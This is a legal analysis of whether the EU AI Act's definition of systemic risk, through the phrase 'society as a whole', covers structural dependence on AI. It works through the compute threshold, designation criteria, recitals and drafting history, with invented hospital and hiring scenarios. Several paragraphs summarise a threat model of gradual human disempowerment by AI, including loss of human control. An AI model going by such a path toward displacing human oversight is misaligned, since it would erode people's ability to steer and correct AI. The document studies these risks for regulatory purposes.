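# Does "society as a whole" in the EU AI Act cover structural dependence on AI?

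## What does the definition say, and what is structural dependence?

The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and applies directly in every member state. Much of it concerns AI systems with a particular use, such as sorting job applications. A separate part concerns general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots and office assistants, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. The Act sets extra duties for the most capable of these models, which it classifies under the legal term "systemic risk".

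The Act's definition of systemic risk refers, among other things, to negative effects on "the society as a whole". That broad phrase might cover a common worry about AI, which is that people, firms and public bodies will come to rely on it so heavily that they can no longer do without it. If such structural dependence is a systemic risk, the companies that develop the largest models must assess and mitigate it, and the European Commission can fine them if they fail to. Otherwise, they may lawfully ignore it, and anyone who wants to deal with it must use other laws or write new ones.

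### The wording

Article 3(65) of the *EU AI Act* (2024) defines "systemic risk" in one long sentence, and nearly every phrase sets a condition.

The definition begins with the word "risk", which Article 3(2) defines as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A risk therefore requires a harm whose likelihood and severity someone can judge. None of the Act's 68 definitions covers "harm", which matters here because people disagree about whether dependence is already a harm or only a condition that makes harm more likely.

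The risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if they match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This threshold moves with the field, so an ability that was exceptional in 2024 may be ordinary two years later. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than a set amount of computation has such capabilities. The legislators explained in Recital 111, one of the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles, that "systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities". Recitals create no duties of their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

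The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' "reach", meaning how widely businesses and individuals use them, or because of negative effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable". Those effects can be on public health, on safety or public security, on fundamental rights, or on "the society as a whole". Reasonably foreseeable effects count, so the damage need not have happened yet. But both reasons are grammatically tied to the phrase about the market, so a strict reader could insist that even a grave effect on society counts only if it also has a significant impact on the market.

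The definition ends with a requirement of spread: "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the company that develops a model, through the firms that integrate it into their products, to the organisations and people who use those products. A defect in a model travels along this chain because every product that uses the model inherits it. It is less obvious how reliance would travel, because it grows where buyers and users decide to rely on something, mostly at the far end of the chain.

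The definition does not mention dependence. The word "dependent" does appear in Article 7, which governs how the Commission may extend the list of high-risk uses. When doing so, the Commission must consider how far people are "dependent on the outcome" of an AI system, in particular because they cannot reasonably opt out of it. That provision concerns a person who faces a decision, for instance about a benefit or a loan, and has no alternative. This is different from a whole society being unable to give up the technology, though the two begin to look similar when enough people are in that position.

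### What providers must do

Article 55 sets duties for the provider of a model classified as presenting systemic risk. The provider is the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market. It must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources in the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

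The definition therefore helps to determine which models fall under Article 55, and it also determines what their providers have to look for. Dependence matters mainly for the second purpose, because the models on which a society is most likely to become dependent are, for now, largely the leading ones, and their providers already have these duties. It is uncertain whether dependence belongs on the list of things they must examine, which the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out in more detail.

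### Dependence, reliance and delegation

In this report, structural dependence means that a society cannot withdraw AI from important functions without intolerable harm or expense. Heavy use alone is not enough. A town hall that drafts every letter with AI is hardly dependent if it could return to its old templates within a week. But a hospital that uses AI for only one task is dependent if it has dismissed everyone who knew how to do that task. What counts as intolerable is a matter of judgement, and it varies with how fast the withdrawal has to happen. Many organisations that could not do without AI tomorrow could do so with five years' notice.

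Such a state usually comes about through cumulative reliance, which is dependence that builds up from many separate choices to use AI, most of them lawful and sensible on their own. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which sorts large-scale AI risks by their causes and shape, describes the same pattern as gradual or accumulative loss of control. It classes the pattern as unintentional, non-linear and the work of many agents, with no single actor causing a single defining event. In its account, the "deep integration of AIs into society leads to structural and systemic weakness", and smaller disruptions wear down resilience until some critical event sets off a catastrophe. This creates a legal difficulty, since Article 55 places its duties on one company at a time.

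Societal delegation means that people and institutions hand over decisions to AI, and not only tasks. A ministry hands over a task when it lets a model draft its replies to benefit claimants, and a decision when the model's output in effect determines who receives the benefit. Delegation usually deepens dependence, because officials who no longer make decisions soon lose the knowledge they would need to start again. But a firm can depend on AI without delegating decisions to it, for example if it cannot work without AI translation while its managers still make every business decision.

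In European debate, "dependence" can also mean reliance on particular suppliers, which is easy to confuse with structural dependence. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions, warned in September 2026 that the drive to expand cloud and AI capacity could leave Europe more dependent on foreign technology companies unless funding and public procurement support European providers (EESC, 2026). Replacing every American or Chinese model with a European one would end that reliance on foreign suppliers, but structural dependence on AI would remain unchanged.

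### Erosion without a failure

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of how reliance on AI could do damage without anything malfunctioning. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well, and they attribute this to two causes. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people, since firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The second cause is easy to overlook because, as they write, "we have never seen its absence".

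Once AI can do most of the work more cheaply, a firm or state loses less by neglecting people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which need little tax from their citizens and can be less responsive to them. They also doubt that one social system would make up for the failure of another. If a government redistributes the profits of AI to people without work, for example, those people come to depend on the government and lose the leverage they had as taxpayers. The process "does not need to emerge from a deliberate scheme or power-grab", and it can continue while every AI system does what its operator asked.

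So their argument covers both dependence on AI and institutions no longer depending on people. They also explain why the reliance on AI would be hard to undo, which bears directly on structural dependence. Firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind competitors that do not. Firms and individuals stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, so the skills decline before the machines are ready, which makes the machines more necessary. As more of social and cultural life passes through AI, avoiding it puts people at a disadvantage and may in places become impossible.

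This argument rests on incentives and historical parallels and includes no measurements. Kulveit and colleagues propose some measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, but these still have to be developed. They conclude that the process could end in the permanent disempowerment of humanity and even extinction, which is a far stronger claim than the legal question requires. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička argues that societies notice what is happening and organise, quarrel and change course, so a slide into catastrophe without serious opposition is implausible. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, arguing that the pressures on each system spill over into the others, so those who resist in one place lose ground in another.

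Jedlička's criticism is a stronger objection to the end of the account than to its beginning. Jedlička also counts path dependence and lock-in among the mechanisms likely to matter as AI spreads, and dependence is a form of lock-in. The Act requires only that effects be reasonably foreseeable, which is a much lower standard than inevitability.

Two of the Commission's advisory bodies share the concern about dependence. On 16 November 2026, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They write in its first sentence that "individuals, organisations and societies are becoming increasingly dependent" on AI systems. They see "new forms of societal and strategic dependency" arising where AI is becoming established, including in government,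 essential public services, critical infrastructure and crisis management. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary from an American educational non-profit, sums up their recommendations as four: keep the rules strong, match the pace of deployment to the danger, build independent capacity to evaluate models, and build a safety system that learns from experience.

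It is unclear whether the advisers treat dependence as a systemic risk in the Act's sense. In the abstract they mention "individual and systemic risks" and then call for effective enforcement of the Act, but they don't refer to the definition in Article 3(65) there or in the opening passage on dependence. "Systemic" is a common word in policy writing, so its use here proves little. The abstract's one explicit remedy for dependence, "reducing strategic dependencies", belongs with technological sovereignty, and so with the supplier problem. The statement is therefore weak evidence about what the legal term covers, but it is good evidence that growing dependence is a recognised concern in Brussels, and so that its effects are foreseeable.

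### Four scenarios

Arguments about dependence tend to slide between quite different situations. Four invented cases will serve as tests of each part of the definition.

In a hypothetical outage, a widely used model stops responding for two days. The hospitals of a whole region use it to write discharge letters, order tests and allocate beds, and two years earlier they gave up their paper forms and cut the clerical posts that went with them. Staff postpone operations and send ambulances elsewhere. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes the disruption of critical infrastructure, but only if it is "serious and irreversible". A two-day outage would probably not meet that test, so it would most likely count as a serious incident because of the harm to patients.

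When thousands of employers screen applicants with tools that run on the same model, they share its errors. If the model slightly undervalues people with gaps in their work history, a woman who spent three years caring for a parent could apply for forty jobs and be rejected for all of them. Forty human recruiters would also make mistakes, but different ones, and some would invite her to an interview. Each employer sees only its own rejection, which looks unremarkable.

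Structural dependence can involve skill loss. For example, a hospital uses a model to read its scans, and trainee radiologists learn to check the model's findings instead of reading the images from scratch. Ten years later, few of them can read scans without the model. Patients may have been better off throughout, and they may never notice the loss of skill if the model keeps working.

Decisions can pass to an AI system step by step while a human remains formally in charge. DG Humana imagines a housing office clerk who oversees a tool that ranks applicants. She may change any placement, but she has forty minutes for two hundred names, or twelve seconds each. The office could have reached this point gradually, with the tool first sorting the files, then suggesting an order, and finally producing a list that stood unless someone objected. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same shift at the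 top of the state, where politicians still pass the laws but turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them.

An outage or a shared error is an event, so an investigator could identify its cause and count the people it hurt. Skill loss and the transfer of decisions have no specific date and perhaps no victim. The cases also make one another worse. An outage in radiology that would have been a nuisance becomes an emergency once doctors can no longer read scans themselves.

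### Three readings

On the broad reading, dependence can itself be a systemic risk under the Act, because the definition lists "the society as a whole" separately from health, safety and rights. A society that can no longer run its hospitals or make its public decisions without AI would have suffered a negative effect, even if every patient recovers and every decision is fair. A provider would then have to examine skill loss and the transfer of decisions to AI as risks in themselves.

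On the middle reading, dependence counts only as a source or amplifier of another harm that the Act covers. In the outage, the harm is to the patients, and the hospitals' reliance explains why so many are affected. A provider would have to consider that reliance when assessing the risk to health. This reading has some textual support in Article 55, which requires providers to assess the sources of systemic risks. If radiologists could not work unaided, the provider would have to consider this only insofar as someone could be harmed as a result.

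On the narrow reading, the definition does not cover dependence, and invoking it confuses a social condition with a legal category. Defenders of this reading can point out that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and that hospitals, employers and housing offices choose for themselves how far to rely on a model. A provider might still have to answer for a defect that harms patients or applicants, but the extent of its customers' dependence would be a matter for the customers, their regulators and the legislature.

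## Does the compute threshold decide which risks count?

Articles 51 and 52 determine which models belong to the class with systemic risk, and so which providers have the duties in Article 55. The best-known test for the class is the amount of computation used to train the model, which has nothing to do with how well a hospital could manage without it. The test would exclude dependence from the risks providers must assess only if it also determined which risks count.

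### The compute presumption

In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 51* classifies a general-purpose AI model as one with systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those". The assessor must judge high-impact capabilities with suitable technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication).

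The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a formula for estimating this figure for many large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training computation, P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values), and D is the number of tokens (the words and word fragments the model processes in training). Six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

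A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, so the presumption applies. A model with half as many parameters trained on the same text takes 6 × 10^24, which is too few for the presumption to apply. The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%, so the true figure for the larger model could be between 8.4 × 10^24 and 1.56 × 10^25, which means it could fall above or below the threshold. In the outage scenario, a failure of the smaller model would harm the hospitals just as much.

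The compute total covers more than the main training run. If a provider generates 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible. But if it distils a model, meaning that it trains a smaller model to imitate a larger "parent" model, it need not count the parent's training. Some distilled models may therefore stay below the threshold, even though they are cheap to run and so suit the routine work in which organisations come to rely on AI. However, in its guidelines the Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a company's own distilled version may not count as a separate model.

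A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will. Since providers allocate computing resources in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the training compute before the main training run begins. Nobody depends on the model at that point, so the threshold can only concern what the model will probably be able to do.

### Designation for reach

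The Commission can also designate a model itself, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. As the law firm behind Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes, it can do so even if the model falls below the compute threshold. *Annex XIII* lists the criteria that it must take into account:

- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the data set;
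- (c) the amount of computation used in training, or related measures such as cost, time and energy;
- (d) the kinds of input and output, such as text or images;
- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it has access to;
- (f) a high impact on the internal market due to its reach, which the annex presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union have access to the model;
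- (g) the number of registered end-users.

Most of these criteria describe the model itself. Only the numbers of business users and end-users measure how widely it is used, and the annex sets no figure for end-users.

Suppose that 30,000 European firms use the 100-billion-parameter model, and that its abilities are ordinary for its time. Whether the Commission could designate it for its impact alone is disputable. Article 51 suggests that it could, since "or" separates capabilities from impact. Recital 111 supports this reading, because it attributes systemic risks to models with high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". In its published questions and answers, the Commission also describes systemic risks as arising from the most advanced models "or from other models that have an equivalent impact".

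The definition of systemic risk supports the opposite reading. If a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, a model without them can hardly present one, however many firms use it. Article 51 is also awkwardly drafted, since the impact must be equivalent to something in a provision that mentions only capabilities. The recital calls for "an overall assessment" of the criteria, which is hard to reconcile with a decision based on one of them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the law's implementation, summarises the Act as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities".

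The Commission's guidelines support both sides. They allow a provider to show that its model poses no systemic risk by showing that it lacks high-impact capabilities, on the ground that systemic risks are specific to those capabilities. But under the same guidelines, the Commission may accept that argument and still designate the model later under Annex XIII. That would make most sense if a model could qualify through its impact, although its capabilities might also have grown in the meantime.

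The Commission probably has the power to designate a model for its impact. Otherwise the words "or an impact" would add nothing to Article 51, and courts try to avoid readings that leave part of a law without effect. But a provider that challenged the designation would have a serious argument from the definition, so the decision would be easier to defend if the Commission could show some evidence of advanced capability as well as wide use. The Commission states, in an answer about AI agents (systems that can take actions as well as produce text), that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" for designation. Autonomy and tool use are capabilities, but they also allow people to hand decisions over to a model.

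Even designating a model solely for its reach would not establish dependence, since people can use a model heavily without depending on it. If two hundred hospitals reorganised their wards around a model, they could hardly do without it, but they would be far fewer than the 10,000 business users that trigger the presumption.

The count could also miss widespread use. In the shared-error scenario, thousands of employers buy screening tools from software companies. If only those companies hold accounts with the model's provider, the model might have a dozen registered business users. The annex does not make clear whether the employers count too.

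The Commission could give dependence more weight in the test, because Article 52 empowers it to specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII. It might, for example, add a criterion on how easily users could replace a model. This would help identify models that people depend on heavily, but a change to an annex could not widen the definition in Article 3(65).

### Arguing that a model presents no systemic risk

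When a provider notifies the Commission that its model has reached the threshold, Article 52 allows it to argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics", but it must supply the evidence. The most obvious argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, despite the computation used to train it. The provider would support this with actual or forecast benchmark results and details of the model's design and training data. The Commission could then assess whether this evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption into question without deciding what "the society as a whole" means.

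The meaning matters a great deal if the provider concedes that its model is highly capable but denies that it presents a systemic risk. The Commission accepts in its guidelines that such cases may exist, but gives no example. It rules out arguments based on existing or planned safeguards. So a provider could not avoid classification by keeping a backup model ready for outages, although it could count the backup towards its duty to mitigate risks under Article 55.

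A model could be among the best at translation, office work and legal drafting but of no use to anyone planning a biological or cyber attack. On the narrow reading, its provider has a good case if it can also rule out the other harms that the Act covers. On the broad reading, the Commission could reply that courts and ministries may become unable to work without the model. On the middle reading, the Commission would also have to point to a resulting harm, such as people losing access to a court when the model fails.

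Defenders of the narrow reading can argue that almost any excellent general-purpose model could attract lasting reliance, so on the broad reading hardly any provider of such a model could show that it presents no systemic risk. They can add that the exception depends on the model's characteristics, while reliance depends largely on what customers do with the model. These arguments have some force, but the legislators wrote "exceptionally", so they can't have expected many providers to succeed. Under either reading, a provider could still show that its model is not among the most advanced.

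Making these arguments does not suspend the provider's duties. Before rejecting them, the Commission must let the provider see the file and respond to a draft decision, and it must give reasons for the final one. A provider that conceded its model's capabilities could therefore require the Commission to explain in writing what it thinks "systemic risk" includes. If the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII instead, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. If a model was designated mainly for its reach, a sharp fall in the number of users would presumably qualify.

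### The guidelines and the 2026 amendments

The July 2025 guidelines do not settle what the term covers. Their section on classification repeats the definition of systemic risk word for word, without explaining "the society as a whole", and then turns to procedure. The guidelines are not binding on providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They cover which companies and models have duties, and the Commission refers providers to codes of practice for measures they may take to fulfil those duties.

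The legislators amended the Act in 2026 with a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists later deadlines for many high-risk systems, new prohibitions, a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office. The change closest to general-purpose models gives the AI Office exclusive oversight of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). None of these changes concerns the definition of systemic risk. The Commission marks the passages that the Omnibus altered in its consolidated text, and none are in Article 51 or Article 52.

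The threshold could change without new legislation. Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust it when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, using a delegated act, a legal measure it adopts under powers granted in the Act. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the figure reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and national governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. An internal Commission note from earlier in the year listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). On 27 July 2026 the threshold was still 10^25.

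If the Commission raised the compute threshold to 10^26, the 200-billion-parameter model would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Unless the model qualified in some other way, its provider would no longer have to assess systemic risks of any kind, though the hospitals that rely on it would be just as dependent. The threshold therefore affects which providers must assess systemic risks, but not whether those risks include dependence.

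### After classification

Articles 51 and 52 do not limit the provider's assessment to the criterion that put its model in the systemic-risk class. A model may be classified because of the computation used to train it, but the European Commission still expects its provider to examine risks such as chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, as its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms. Training compute does not measure those risks either, so its failure to measure dependence is not an objection to the broad reading.

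The criteria on reach support the broad reading less than they first seem to. They show that the legislators cared how widely people use a model, but as a reason to supervise its provider, not as a harm in itself. After all, the Act is also meant to promote the uptake of AI. The criteria fit the middle reading well, because a defect in a widely used model can hurt more people.

Assessment also lasts much longer than classification. A provider may have to notify the Commission before training ends, but under the guidelines it should assess and mitigate systemic risks continuously while the model is in use. By the third year, hospitals may rely on the model as heavily as those in the outage scenario. The provider could not have observed that reliance when it notified the Commission, but it could in the third year. If the definition covers dependence, the provider would have to take that reliance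 into account.

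## How wide is "society as a whole" when read in context?

EU courts have settled methods for interpreting an unclear phrase in context. If the words "the society as a whole" stood alone, almost any lasting change in how people live and work could count as an effect on it. The courts' methods rule out the widest readings but leave more than one possible.

### How EU courts read a law

A judge begins with the ordinary meaning of the words, then looks at their context (the neighbouring provisions and the law as a whole) and the legislators' purpose. Lawyers call these the literal, systematic and teleological methods. If a phrase is still unclear, the drafting history may help by showing what the legislators changed. Comparing language versions may also help, because an EU regulation has equal force in all 24 official languages, and a sentence that allows two readings in English may allow only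 one in German. If the versions conflict, none automatically prevails, and the court returns to context and purpose.

*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a European Commission study published in October 2026, applies these methods to the part of the Code on who inside a provider is responsible for managing systemic risk. It looks especially at a measure that requires providers to allocate four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The analysis covers wording, context and purpose, then two general principles of EU law. Proportionality means that a burden should be no heavier than its aim requires, and *effet utile* means that a provision should be read so that it has some practical effect. The study turns the result into a checklist for companies.

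Its subject is much narrower than the definition of systemic risk, but the same tools apply to that definition. *Effet utile* favours a reading on which "society as a whole" covers something that the rest of the list does not, whereas proportionality favours one that a provider can comply with at reasonable cost.

Much of the argument about dependence relies on recitals, which have limited legal force. The standard authority is *Nilsson & Ors* (1998), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Communities. Swedish prosecutors had charged a farmer and two others over the insemination of cows with semen from Belgian Blue bulls, a heavily muscled breed in which calving more often requires a Caesarean section. Under an EU directive, member states could not refuse bulls that had passed certain tests in another member state. One recital stated that breeders must avoid "any impairment of the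 pedigree", and the Swedish court asked whether this allowed Sweden to refuse the bulls. The Court replied that a preamble "has no binding legal force" and cannot justify departing from a directive's provisions. It also saw no conflict between the recital and the provisions, because the tests already served the recital's aim.

A recital to the AI Act can therefore help a court choose between readings that the definition allows, but it cannot add a risk that the definition excludes. If the definition covers dependence, dependence remains covered even if a recital does not mention it.

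### A catch-all, or one more item on a list?

"The society as a whole" comes last in its list, after public health, safety, public security and fundamental rights. It might cover every bad effect that the first four items miss. Or those items might limit its meaning, under the old rule of thumb that general words at the end of a list cover only things of the same kind as the specific words before them.

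*Effet utile* supports the residual view, since "society as a whole" would be pointless if it covered only health, safety, security and rights. The wording of another definition in the same article also supports it. The definition of "widespread infringement" in Article 3(61) refers to harm to "the collective interests of individuals" in several member states, which means many individual injuries added together. The legislators chose a different phrase for systemic risk, which suggests a kind of damage that is more than the sum of injuries to individuals. Recital 5 also includes societal harm among the kinds of harm that AI may cause (Council of the EU, 2024, German version).

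But the earlier items set a standard for how serious an effect must be. Public authorities already protect each of these interests, and a court can usually recognise an injury to them. If most people stopped writing their own letters, society would be affected and many would regret it, but the effect would hardly be as serious as an epidemic or a breach of fundamental rights.

The argument from *effet utile* also fails to show that "society as a whole" covers dependence, because the phrase has a use without it. Suppose that fabricated recordings discredit an election. Nobody's health or safety suffers, and it might be difficult to show that any particular voter's rights were infringed, but the damage to society is plain. The phrase would cover this case even if it were read narrowly, in light of the other items in the list. The items also overlap, so the drafters evidently did not give every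 item a separate scope. In German, for example, "safety" and "public security" become "die Sicherheit, die öffentliche Sicherheit", and the second sounds like a part of the first.

Both sides can draw on the Act's definition of a "serious incident". It covers death and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment, but it does not list harm to society. A defender of the narrow reading could call the broad reading absurd, because a provider might have to assess skill loss for years without ever having an incident to report. But this difference makes sense, because an incident is an event and a risk need not be one. The definition also shows that the legislators could write a closed list when they wanted one.

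The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the compromise text sent to member states for approval in January 2024, has a covering note that supports a narrow reading. According to the note, apart from an opening statement of purpose, the text refers only to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The note was wrong about systemic risk, because the definition in the same document already included "the society as a whole". The note may show what some governments thought they were approving, but the document they received also contained the definition. A recital in the 2026 amending law, in the French text from the Council of the EU, likewise describes the Act as protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. However, the recital describes the rules for AI systems, and systemic risk falls under the separate rules for models.

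The Act's purpose is also mixed. According to the first recital, it is meant to promote the uptake of "human centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law. A law meant to promote uptake can't sensibly treat widespread use as a harm in itself. But few people would call AI human-centric if officials could no longer make decisions without it.

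The most persuasive reading lies between the two extremes. On this reading, "society as a whole" covers serious damage to something people hold in common, such as credible elections or working public services, even if no individual victim comes forward. It does not cover mere changes in habit or heavy use of AI. It could cover a country that can no longer run its hospitals without AI, if that inability counts as a harm.

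### Recital 110

*Recital 110* gives examples of systemic risks, and dependence on AI is not among them. The list is not exhaustive, since systemic risks "include, but are not limited to" the effects it names. These are major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, negative effects on "democratic processes, public and economic security", and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The recital also lists concerns that "international approaches have so far identified", including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful bias and disinformation.

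"Democratic processes" is the most useful phrase for the broad reading because it confirms that the legislators had in mind damage to institutions as well as to people. If ministers and members of parliament accepted a model's advice on which laws to pass because they could no longer judge it, it would be easy to argue that this affected democratic processes. It would be much harder to argue this about a housing office that lets a tool rank applicants, because that is public administration, and the people it treats unfairly have rights of their own.

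In Brussels, "economic security" usually refers to hostile states, fragile supply chains and reliance on foreign suppliers. It therefore fits supplier dependence better than structural dependence, even though an economy that stops when a model stops is not secure. The term would cover a foreign government's threat to cut European firms off from a model. The firms' inability to manage without AI would then explain why the threat worked, which is how the middle reading treats dependence.

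The recital ends with the risk that one event could set off "a chain reaction" whose damage might extend to "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". The outage scenario fits this closely, because the diverted ambulances would soon fill the neighbouring hospitals too, and this would not happen without the dependence. But the passage starts from "a particular event", which does not describe ten years of declining skill among radiologists. It therefore supports treating dependence as something that amplifies a harm, but offers little basis for treating it as the harm itself.

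The same passage also supports the broad reading on a smaller point, the scale of the effect. If a chain reaction across one city or one field of activity can be a systemic risk, an effect on "society as a whole" need not reach all 450 million people in the Union, or even a whole country. "As a whole" then describes the kind of damage more than the number of people who suffer it. A purely local problem would probably still not be enough, because Article 55 refers to systemic risks "at Union level".

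According to the recital, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, can arise at any point in its lifecycle, and depend on factors such as reliability, autonomy, access to tools, and "release and distribution strategies". Several of these also affect dependence. For example, if a company turns its model on by default in office software used by half of Europe's town halls, that distribution choice will affect how many clerks can still work without the model in five years. But nothing in the list concerns how easily users could replace the model or return to older methods, which is what distinguishes dependence from use.

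The European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a draft from the last days of the negotiations, had a slightly wider list. Its passage on content ended with "or otherwise harmful content", words that are missing from the final recital. The legislators had evidently become wary of a catch-all for content, and a defender of the narrow reading could argue that courts should not create another one out of "society as a whole". But the legislators kept "society as a whole" when they removed the other general phrase, and they kept it in the more important place.

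Anyone who works with so long a recital has to select from it. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts how well 27 measures would reduce the systemic risks in the Act. They condensed those risks into four categories:

- disruptions of critical sectors;
- negative effects on democratic processes;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
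- harmful bias and discrimination.

The four risk categories used by Uuk and colleagues leave out dependence, but they also leave out economic security, cyberattacks and loss of control, all of which appear in the recital. The survey asked people to rate 27 measures several times, so the list of categories had to be short. Before narrowing the list to four, Uuk and colleagues also mention effects on the labour market and the environment as systemic risks. The four categories are best read as a practical selection, and they are poor evidence that the legal term covers nothing else.

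The measures the experts favoured suit sudden harms better than gradual ones. Depending on the category, 70% to 91% agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective, and 70% to 86% said the same of risk assessments before release. Incident reports would help after an outage, but neither measure would reveal much about what trainee radiologists can do ten years after a model's release.

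### From "and" to "or"

The definition also requires "a significant impact on the Union market", and the wording that links this condition to society changed late in the drafting. In both the December 2023 draft and the January 2024 compromise, a systemic risk had to affect the internal market significantly "due to its reach, and with" negative effects on health, safety, society and so on. The published text, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, instead has "due to their reach, or due to" such effects.

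Under the earlier wording, a risk needed both an impact on the market through reach and negative effects, which did not have to pass through the market. Under the published wording, an impact on the market is always necessary, but either reach or negative effects can cause it. The German version is unambiguous on this point, which shows that the "or" in the English version is not a mistake. As reproduced by Ukrow (2025) in *Verordnung der EU über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI-VO)*, a commentary issued by the media regulator of Rhineland-Palatinate, the German text repeats "aufgrund" ("because of") before each cause and puts the effects on the Union market at the end, as the result of either.

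The change was probably made during the final linguistic revision. The member states received the January text "subject to revision by the lawyer linguists", who check that a law is clear and means the same in every language but are not supposed to alter what the legislators agreed. A provider could therefore argue that the legislators never meant to drop the double condition, and that reach without negative effects should still not be enough. But Parliament and the Council adopted the published words, and a court would start with them. The legislators could also have restored the "and" in 2026, when they rewrote one definition in Article 3 and added two others, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows that they left this definition unchanged.

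The new wording could cover dependence even without a negative effect on "society as a whole". If a model's reach has a significant impact on the market, the definition no longer strictly requires any of the listed negative effects. It still requires a "risk", and so some harm, but read literally, that harm could be of any kind. A lawyer could argue that a model that 30,000 firms rely on has a significant market impact through its reach, and that the firms' inability to work without it is the harm.

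A court would probably resist such a literal reading. It would make the list almost superfluous for popular models, and even a minor nuisance could become a systemic risk if enough people used the model that caused it. The examples in recital 110 are all far more serious than that. The drafting history also counts against the literal reading, because the negotiators plainly thought of reach and negative effects as belonging together. The list should therefore guide which kinds of harm count, even for a model with enormous reach.

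The Act does not specify how large the impact on the market must be, and "impact" does not have to mean damage. The condition can't be very demanding, because the legislators regarded the release of a biological weapon as a systemic risk, even though its main harm would not be to trade. They seem to have assumed that any sufficiently grave harm would disturb the market. Dependence would satisfy the condition more directly than most of the risks in the recital. If thousands of firms have reorganised their work around a few models and dismissed the staff who used to do it, the markets for labour and software have already changed.

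### Does slow accumulation count as propagation?

The last condition is "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". In English, it is unclear whether this refers to the risk, the impact on the market or the negative effects. In German, the relative pronoun is plural, which rules out the risk, and it directly follows "erhebliche Auswirkungen auf den Unionsmarkt" (significant effects on the Union market), so it most naturally refers to those effects. The German verb is also reflexive ("sich verbreiten"), so the effects spread by themselves, whereas "can be propagated" might suggest that someone has to propagate them.

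Neither version mentions speed. "At scale" concerns extent, so something that takes fifteen years to reach every hospital in Europe is not excluded just because it spreads slowly.

The more serious objection is that reliance, unlike a flaw in a model, doesn't spread through the value chain. If forty hospitals stop training radiologists to work unaided, each has made its own decision, though some may have followed others' example. On this view, the value chain carries the model's ability to read scans, but the loss of skill arises separately at each hospital.

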